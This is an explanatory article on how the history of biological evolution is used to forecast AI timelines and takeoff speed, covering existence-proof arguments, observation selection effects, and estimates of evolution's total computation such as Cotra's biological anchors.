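# Biological evolution as evidence for AI timelines and takeoff speed

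## What is being compared, and what the forecasts are about

Natural selection is the only known process that has produced human-level intelligence without a designer, so people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) treat its history as evidence. Some take it to show that machines as capable as people are possible and perhaps not far off. Others use it to estimate how much computation such machines will need, or to argue that the last stage of their development will be abrupt. Critics reply that evolution and AI research are too different for the comparison to support any of these conclusions. The two sides disagree about biology, such as how often intelligence evolved and how ability relates to brain size, and about which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI development.

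### When, and how fast

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so they depend on how that level is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for the agreement is 2050.

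*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much earlier forecast than the panel's. It puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Its milestone is AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is if anything harder to reach than the panel's, so definitions cannot explain the two-decade difference between the forecasts. Timing may explain some of it, because the panel answered in the spring, before METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say that estimate was the biggest single influence on their forecast.

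Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones, which is a separate question from when powerful AI arrives. Powerful AI could arrive in 2060 and transform the world within a week, or it could begin to transform the world next year and take thirty years to finish. In a gradual takeoff, governments and developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems before the strongest ones exist, but a sudden takeoff may not give them time to do so.

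Writers have measured takeoff speed in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts dates for several milestones, including the full automation of coding and AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each date is a timelines forecast, and the time between two of them measures takeoff speed.

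The most common test comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who proposed it in 2018. It counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has seen. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, and he would count one that took a few years as moderate. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's account of a debate between him and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that he still gave a fast one about one chance in three.

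*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies the test to the past. It looks for any period in which the world economy doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times as many, and finds two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of a doubling in the previous 24,000 years. Estimates of output for these periods are sparse, especially for the older one. If they are accurate, a fast takeoff would be very unusual but not entirely unprecedented.

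### Continuous and discontinuous progress

Progress is continuous when it roughly follows the earlier trend, and discontinuous when it lands far above it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. For example, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a wider search through the history of technology, lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one interesting measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

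Whether progress looks sudden or gradual depends partly on what is measured. Light-emitting diodes appeared around 1960 and improved very sharply in the 1990s, so a graph of their efficiency alone shows a leap, while a graph of the efficiency of all electric lighting shows a fairly steady climb. Measures of AI progress could differ in a similar way. AI ability on some test might jump while world output barely changes, because firms and laws adapt slowly, or output might rise smoothly over a series of technical jumps.

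Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each improvement may come only slightly sooner than the one before. AI Impacts point out that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, however fast it became. Christiano's test allows for this. An economy passes if each doubling takes half as long as the last, because doublings of eight, four and two years come before the one-year doubling. An economy that goes straight from doubling every 23 years to doubling in one year fails.

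### Natural selection as a search

Offspring differ slightly from their parents and from one another, and they can pass some of these differences on through their genes. Genetic variants that help their carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common. Over many generations, this amounts to a search through possible organisms, and AI forecasters usually describe it that way.

Evolution is a search without foresight. Whether a mutation spreads depends on its effects under current conditions, not on what it might make possible a million years later. The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. A mutation that makes the brain slightly larger will spread only if it leads to enough additional surviving young to make up for the extra energy, within the lifetimes of the animals that have it or their close kin. Natural selection therefore favours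 intelligence only where it helps with reproduction, and whether it does depends on conditions that constantly change.

The arguments often refer to humans, chimpanzees, corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays) and octopuses. Fossils and genetic comparisons give only approximate dates for their common ancestors.

| Relatives of humans | Last ancestor shared with humans | What it was |
|---|---|---|
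| Chimpanzees | 6 to 7 million years ago | An African ape |
| Corvids | About 320 million years ago | A small, lizard-like land animal |
| Octopuses | 550 to 600 million years ago | A small, worm-like sea animal with a simple nervous system at most |

Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, and our species is about 300,000 years old. Crows and octopuses both solve problems that their ancestors in the table almost certainly could not, so their lineages acquired those abilities separately from ours. Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage, have existed for roughly the last 1% of the time since our ancestors split from those of the octopus.

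### Computation, and what plays the part of evolution

AI researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Training is the process that adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until it performs well, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of a good AI chip of the mid-2020s, would take about 16,000 years to do this. Companies finish in months because they run many thousands of chips together. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months.

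Comparing evolution with AI requires deciding which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out the usual vocabulary in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man, one algorithm chooses moves based on what is on the screen, and a second edits the first so that it tends to play better. The second is usually gradient descent, which changes the first algorithm's numbers in small steps in the direction that reduces its errors. The algorithm that edits is called the outer algorithm, and the one that plays is called the inner algorithm. In evolution, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one.

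Evolution can also be compared to the search done by human researchers, who try designs for AI systems, keep what works and discard the rest. In that comparison, gradient descent is one of the things the search found, rather than the counterpart of evolution.

| | In nature | If training is the counterpart of evolution | If research is the counterpart of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer algorithm | Natural selection, searching over brains | Gradient descent | Researchers, searching over designs |
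| Inner algorithm | The brain, including its way of learning | The trained model | The learning algorithm, such as gradient descent |

Byrnes prefers a picture close to the right-hand column. In it, engineers take the place of evolution, and the program code they write corresponds to the human genome. Learning during a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to the trained model.

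If training corresponds to evolution, the natural benchmark for training compute is all the computation that nervous systems performed over hundreds of millions of years. Forecasters call this assumption the evolution anchor. The benchmark is smaller by many powers of ten if training corresponds to growing up, because it then covers only what one human brain computes between birth and adulthood.

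The same vocabulary helps to sort the comparisons. Some concern the outer algorithm, for instance whether developers, who always want useful systems, search the way natural selection does under its shifting conditions. Others concern the inner algorithm, as when forecasters guess what an artificial network can do from the abilities of animals with a similar number of neurons. Estimates of evolution's total computation involve both, since they depend on how much each brain computes and how many brains the search went through. Still other comparisons concern only effects, not the workings behind them. The best known starts from the human-chimpanzee gap, the large difference in what the two species have achieved despite their recent common ancestor and similar brains. Takeoff forecasts are about effects, so similar workings support them only if there is some further reason to think that similar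 workings will have similar effects.

### From evolution to a forecast

Most of the arguments have the same form: evolution had some property, AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way, so AI development will have that property too. The disagreement is nearly always about the resemblance, since few people dispute that evolution produced human intelligence or that humans have outdone chimpanzees. How much resemblance an argument needs depends on its conclusion.

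Of the arguments from evolution, the existence proof requires the least similarity between natural selection and engineering. If an unguided process built a brain that can do mathematics, then physical systems that can do mathematics are possible, and engineers may be able to build one. The argument doesn't show when they might do so. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible well over a hundred million years before anyone built an aeroplane, but nobody could have predicted the year 1903 by watching them.

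A numerical bound requires further assumptions. Suppose someone estimates how many operations all nervous systems performed during the evolution of human intelligence. That figure is an upper bound on the computation needed to develop AI only if developers can search at least as efficiently as evolution did, and only if the estimate omits no other large computation that the search required.

A prediction about the shape of progress depends most on the resemblance between evolution and AI research. AI Impacts use the name "hominid variation" for the argument that, because humans became vastly more successful than their close relatives in a short stretch of evolutionary time, AI may also leap forward somewhere near the human level. This argument requires that small changes in design can produce large changes in achievement in machines, as they did in brains. It also requires that "short" has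 the same meaning in both cases. Six or seven million years is about 260,000 human generations, which is short only relative to the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it. The same proportion of AI research's roughly seventy years, about 1%, is some eight months, but nothing in biology establishes that a proportion is the right measure to apply to AI.

Forecasters sometimes argue from a property that AI has and evolution lacked. A trained AI model can be copied in minutes, whereas every human brain has to grow and learn from the beginning, so AI might spread and improve much faster than any animal did. This forecast rests on facts about AI, and the history of evolution serves only as a contrast.

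An observation's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports one hypothesis over another. If a leap like the one from apes to humans had a 60% chance in a world where intelligence generally advances by jumps, and a 20% chance in a world where it generally advances smoothly, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of jumps. Someone who started with a 20% probability of jumps, or odds of 1 to 4, should then move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

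## The case that evolution shows human-level AI is within reach

The evolution of human intelligence shows that human-level AI is possible, but not when it will arrive. Several writers have gone further and argued that, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any planning, engineers will probably produce it too, and before long. If they are right, the history of life is also evidence about AI timelines.

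### Moravec and Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that clever animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree, such as octopuses and crows, are a sign that intelligence is easier to build than people assume. He thought engineers could match evolution because both search for good designs and both can save effort by working in stages. Suppose a device has 20 parts, with ten options for each. Trying every combination would take 10²⁰ trials. If a designer can settle four groups of five parts separately, each group takes 10⁵ trials, for a total of 400,000, plus the work of fitting the groups together. Natural selection built animals in stages like these, from proteins to cells to organs. Moravec concluded that if something has evolved, designing its equal cannot be impossibly hard.

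Moravec compared computing power in AI to engine power in flight. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that refinements can come later. He estimated that the computers of his day were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. He thought the industry could close that gap in ten years and that machines might equal people by the next decade.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read a version of the essay and doubted its conclusions. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) warned that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. He believed AI lacked the necessary ideas, and programmers cannot get those ideas just from knowing that brains evolved.

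The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010). His premises were that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long. He concluded that they will do so unless something prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it. He defended the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

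Chalmers saw that an opponent could accept that evolution produced human-level intelligence and still reject his conclusion, for instance by holding that evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck. He therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must deny the first premise, which is about what happened on Earth. This makes the disagreement easier to locate, but it gives no reason to think that evolution succeeded without extraordinary luck.

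### Two arguments from the same fact

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took up that question. They found two different arguments in what Moravec and Chalmers had written. One of them, the argument from problem difficulty, runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Since evolution succeeded, the task must be "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
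3. A task that is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building human-level AI is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

This argument uses evolution only to estimate how hard it is to build human-level AI. Engineers might build it in a way that has nothing in common with natural selection.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms starts from the same two premises and adds a method. Programmers can write genetic algorithms, which make many variants of a design, keep the better ones, vary those and repeat. If computers soon become fast enough to carry out as much selection as our ancestors went through, programmers can evolve human-level intelligence inside them. This would require an extremely large computer, but no ingenuity or understanding of how intelligence works. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that even another century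 of growth in computing power at the historical rate would not be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution. A better-designed search would need less computing power, but they could not say how much less, so they gave more attention to the argument from problem difficulty.

Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, objected to Chalmers that evolution might require more complexity than anyone could reproduce artificially. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that an artificial process only has to resemble evolution in producing an intelligent system, and may take a quite different route. He admitted that he could not rule out Plotnitsky's worry, but said he would be surprised if it were correct.

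### From what evolution can do to what engineers can do

In these arguments, a task is "non-hard" for evolution if evolution reliably completes it on planets like ours, even if that takes billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Shulman and Bostrom cite computer scientist Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. A search of that size might succeed nearly every time at a task that a few thousand researchers would fail to complete in a few decades. The argument that engineers can repeat what evolution did therefore depends on engineers being much better at searching than evolution.

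In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treated the difficulty of evolving something as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it. Shulman gave fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Unlike natural selection, engineers have theories and can plan, so they can skip designs that would obviously fail and accept a temporary loss for a later gain. Shulman granted that engineers' advantage may vary from problem to problem.

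How easily engineers can match evolution seems to vary. Bacteria have been copying themselves for more than three billion years, and no engineer of Moravec's time could build a machine that did the same from simple chemicals. Flight is a better example for the optimists. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a forecaster who expects aeroplanes to arrive around when engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic replies that evolution needed billions of generations to work out the details of a bird, so matching its muscle power doesn't tell us when aeroplanes will arrive. The historical data support the forecaster. But flight is only one example, and people comparing AI with past inventions can choose from many others, some of which went much less smoothly.

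Shulman and Bostrom themselves object that the argument needs a reason for confidence in engineers that doesn't depend on evolution. It is circular to say that engineers can build intelligence because evolution did, and that they can match evolution because they can build intelligence. Too much confidence in engineers also makes the argument pointless, because if they can solve problems that are extremely difficult for blind selection, it doesn't matter whether intelligence was one of them.

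The evolutionary argument has force only for people who think engineers' chances of building human-level AI depend on how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster gives engineers a 90% chance of succeeding this century whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve, and another gives them 5% either way. Neither should change their forecast on learning that it is not hard to evolve. A third forecaster gives engineers a 60% chance if intelligence is not hard to evolve and 10% if it is, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall forecast is 35%, and it would rise to 60% if they learned that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

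There is now much more direct evidence about the engineers than there was in 2012. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find useful signals in trends in computing power and company investment, and in how regularly models improve as developers make them larger. They report that central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s. A forecaster who trusts this direct evidence has less need for an argument from evolution.

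### Why every civilisation finds that it evolved

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments assume that because intelligence evolved on Earth, it is not hard to evolve. That kind of inference seems reasonable for most traits. Sonar, for example, is probably not absurdly difficult to evolve, because if it were, we would not expect to find it in bats and dolphins. Shulman pointed out that we cannot reason about intelligence in the same way, because on a planet where intelligence had not evolved, nobody would be there to ask how hard it was.

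This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes produce observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple designs for intelligence exist, a smooth series of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved there. The fact that our ancestors evolved intelligence therefore does not tell us which case we are in.

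The example's figure of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ works only if the universe is enormous. The statistician Radford Neal estimates that the observable universe has about 10²² planets, assuming one life-bearing planet per star. If there were only that many planets and Hard Intelligence were true, almost certainly no civilisation would have evolved anywhere, so our existence would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence. The selection effect hides the difficulty completely only if there are so many planets that intelligence was bound to evolve somewhere. Cosmologists do take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite, and the selection effect could also hide much less extreme odds in a smaller universe. If one planet in 10¹⁵ produced intelligence, 10²² planets would produce about ten million civilisations, and each might look at its own history and conclude that intelligence evolves easily.

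Odds like those would badly weaken the argument from evolutionary algorithms. A programmer who reran the evolution of a single planet would almost certainly get no intelligence, and would have to simulate something like 10¹⁵ planets to have a good chance of success. The argument from problem difficulty would also be weaker, because evolution would no longer show that the problem is manageable, though it might still be manageable for some other reason.

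### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, a chosen group such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the further Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is, other things equal, a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" to mean both principles together.

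They explain the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

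This calculation uses SSA, with everyone God created as the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, so you were certain to be in one of them. If it landed tails, only ten people in a thousand are, so the chance was 1 in 100. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms is therefore a hundred times more probable on heads, and the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101.

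Under SIA, the probability of heads before you see your room number is only 1/101, because tails creates a hundred times as many people and so a hundred times as many chances for you to exist. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, which brings its probability back to 1/2.

| Probability of heads | Before you learn your room number | After you learn that it is 10 or lower |
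|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The choice of reference class affects the probabilities SSA gives when used alone, but not those SIA gives. Let C be the number of observers in the reference class if a hypothesis is true, and D the number whose evidence is the same as yours. With SSA alone, you multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by D/C. With SIA you also multiply by C, which cancels and leaves only D. In the coin toss, D is ten either way, while C is ten for heads and a thousand for tails, so SSA gives heads a probability of 100/101. If you count only people who have already found themselves in the first ten rooms, C is also ten either way, and SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2.

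### What the rules imply about intelligence

On SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class and a large enough universe, our existence does not favour either Non-hard or Hard Intelligence, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever is true. Facts about Earth that intelligence did not require can still be evidence. If you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. Shulman and Bostrom therefore turn to evidence that the selection effect does not undermine, chiefly clever animals outside our own line of descent and the timing of major steps in evolution. They think it gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support.

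Under SIA, whether intelligence is hard to evolve hardly depends on the biological evidence. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as Hard Intelligence would, so anyone who began undecided should now consider it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

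Our observations limit how easily intelligence can evolve. We evolved about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and if intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it came so late. We also see no aliens, who might have settled Earth before humans evolved if civilisations were common and able to travel between stars. Someone who accepts SIA can explain their absence by supposing that such travel is practically impossible or that civilisations usually destroy themselves first, since either would allow many civilisations like ours to exist. Katja Grace argues that very powerful AI ought to make interstellar travel easier, so SIA and the absence of aliens together should make us doubt that such AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom think other consequences of SIA may make her point moot, but it still complicates the case that SIA favours AI.

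Observers could also be numerous even if some stages of evolution were hard. Turchin (2020) argues in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* that this sort of reasoning favours universes in which life spreads between stars. Life could then be common even if it almost never began from scratch. A rare origin of life would matter little for AI, because programmers do not have to create life, but a fluke in the early evolution of brains might matter a great deal.

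### Too much from too little

The usual objection to SIA is that it yields enormous confidence from almost no evidence. In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, scientists have two equally plausible theories, one implying about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first is a trillion times more likely and keeps believing it whatever the experiments show, because the chance of fraud or error in the experiments is always greater than one in a trillion. SIA also makes you certain that the universe has infinitely many observers like you if you give that any chance at all. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a 2001 critique of SIA, concludes that there is no compelling evidence for it apart from its usefulness against the Doomsday Argument.

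The Doomsday Argument is a difficulty for SSA. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you reason as though you were randomly sampled from all humans who will ever live, your early position makes a total of a few hundred billion people more likely than hundreds of trillions, and so makes it more likely that humanity will die out fairly soon. SIA cancels this conclusion. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the argument absurd, mainly because its result depends on a choice of reference class that has nothing to do with facts about the world.

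Neal proposes dropping both assumptions and using ordinary conditional probability. You take everything you know, including all your memories, and ask how probable it is under each theory that someone with exactly those memories exists. This requires no choice of reference class, but the results usually agree with SIA. A particular set of memories is so improbable that even a very large universe is unlikely to contain it, so doubling the number of civilisations doubles the chance that someone with your memories exists. Like SIA, this method therefore strongly favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily.

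Neal defends the preference by separating two versions of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the first, the theories differ about the size of the universe, and Neal draws no firm conclusion. In the second, they agree about its size but differ about how densely observers fill it. The second version bears on how hard intelligence is to evolve. Neal's example is a 1983 theory that planets like Earth form only in a special region containing perhaps 1 to 10% of the galaxy. He imagines that a few beings made of plasma live in every star, including the Sun, whether or not the theory is true. If the beings in the Sun discover that Earth is inhabited before they know where in the galaxy they are, they should count the discovery against the theory, because their star was unlikely to be in the special region. They have the same evidence as we do, so Neal thinks we should agree with them. If the theory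 about planets is replaced with Hard Intelligence, the beings in the Sun should be almost certain that it is false.

A defender of SSA can avoid disagreeing with the plasma beings by putting them and us in one reference class. But the beings must then favour the theory that planets are rare before they have made any observations, only because that theory would make beings like themselves a larger share of all observers. Neal thinks this repeats the mistake of the Doomsday Argument.

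If the universe is large enough, ordinary conditioning may also stop favouring the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Neal estimates that another person with exactly your memories becomes likely only if the universe is bigger than its observable part by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30 billion. Beyond that size, someone with your memories almost certainly exists however rarely intelligence evolves, so your existence is no longer evidence about how easily it evolves. Neal warns that reasoning about infinite universes needs great care because ordinary assumptions, such as that each person is unique, may fail there.

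In his reply, Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to SIA and agreed that the selection effect does not undercut the evidence from octopus intelligence. He still thought it best to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. His main argument relied on the prospect of brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain in a machine. That argument requires the means to copy a brain, but it does not depend on how many planets failed to evolve one.

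## The case that evolution's total computation bounds the cost of AI

If engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, developing human-level AI would take no more computation than evolution used. Forecasters can also use the trend in the price of computing power to estimate when anyone could afford that much. Their estimates of evolution's total run from about 10³⁵ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, mainly because they disagree about what to count.

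### Counting neurons

As part of their argument from evolutionary algorithms, Shulman and Bostrom made an early estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the relevant part of evolution in one year. They counted only evolution since the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because a programmer can skip much of what natural selection did. For example, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy.

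A genetic algorithm has to test the variants it makes, and testing them usually takes far more computation than making them. To test a design for a brain, the computer might have to simulate that brain while it grows, learns and acts. For this reason Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because many small insects have only a few thousand, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add very little to this, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

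The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the programmer wants. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies this by roughly 1,000 to 10,000, to as much as about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units need roughly a hundredth to a thousandth as much computation as the very simple model, or as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

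To fit a billion years into one, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life:

- with the cheapest model, 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s
- with the most expensive, 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end is right, but their own inputs imply a lower end of 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times higher than the one they give. The corrected figure also fits better with their remark that another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, or about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. Supercomputers would then reach about 10³¹ FLOP/s, roughly the published lower end but a thousand times short of the corrected one.

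A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range gives a total of roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. All of that spread comes from not knowing how much detail in a neuron matters.

### Cotra's anchors

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation interested in AI safety, asked Cotra, a senior researcher there, in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020) released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that many of the numbers were still in flux. The report concerns transformative AI, which it defines as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford it.

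Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used several biological quantities, or anchors, as guesses at the computation needed to train one, and gave each a weight. For the evolution anchor, she supposed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons.

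Shulman and Bostrom get nearly the same total when they use the neuron model that needs the least computation. This agreement offers less support than it seems to, because they counted insects while Cotra counted worms, and a more detailed neuron model would raise either estimate by many orders of magnitude.

The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times larger than the lifetime anchor, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which Cotra took to last 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Joseph Carlsmith's median guess in a report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). His figure is very uncertain, since published estimates range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

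Cotra thought 10²⁴ FLOP was too low to be believable. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, one reason was that machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that a figure that low would have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough computation for transformative AI. Her adjusted lifetime anchor has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP.

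The genome anchor falls between the other two. Evolution produced a genome of only about 750 million bytes, which sets up a brain that learns the strengths of connections the genome doesn't specify. Cotra supposed that a transformative model might need about as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as the genome has bytes. The model would perform as much computation per second of experience as a brain. Testing whether a change had helped would take years of experience, much as natural selection works only as fast as animals live and breed. But gradient descent would find useful changes far more efficiently than blind mutation. The median estimate is about 10³³ FLOP, a hundred million times below the evolution anchor.

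Three further anchors received most of the weight. They combine the brain's processing speed with the number of parameters that artificial networks of that speed usually have. They differ in how much experience the model needs to process to show whether a change to it helped.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
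| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022), the economist David Roodman objected to averaging frameworks that disagree so much and preferred to combine them in a single model. In that model, learning during a lifetime corresponds to one complete training run, which tests one design, and evolution corresponds to the search through designs. The computation needed to develop AI is then the computation per run multiplied by the number of designs that researchers have to try. At 10²⁴ FLOP a run, a million full-sized trials would take 10³⁰ FLOP. On this view, the evolution anchor is so high mostly because natural selection tested so many designs, and engineers may need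 to test far fewer.

### From an anchor to a date

Forecasters convert an anchor into a date by estimating when a developer will be able to afford the required computation. The amount a developer can afford is its spending multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The required amount starts at the anchor and shrinks as researchers find more efficient algorithms.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by meanderingmoose, lists Cotra's inputs. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it is a millionth of its 2020 level. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US output. That limit was about $200 billion and grows by 3% a year. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, down to a floor that depends on the anchor. The evolution anchor's floor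 is 0.001% of its 2020 requirement, or 10³⁶ FLOP.

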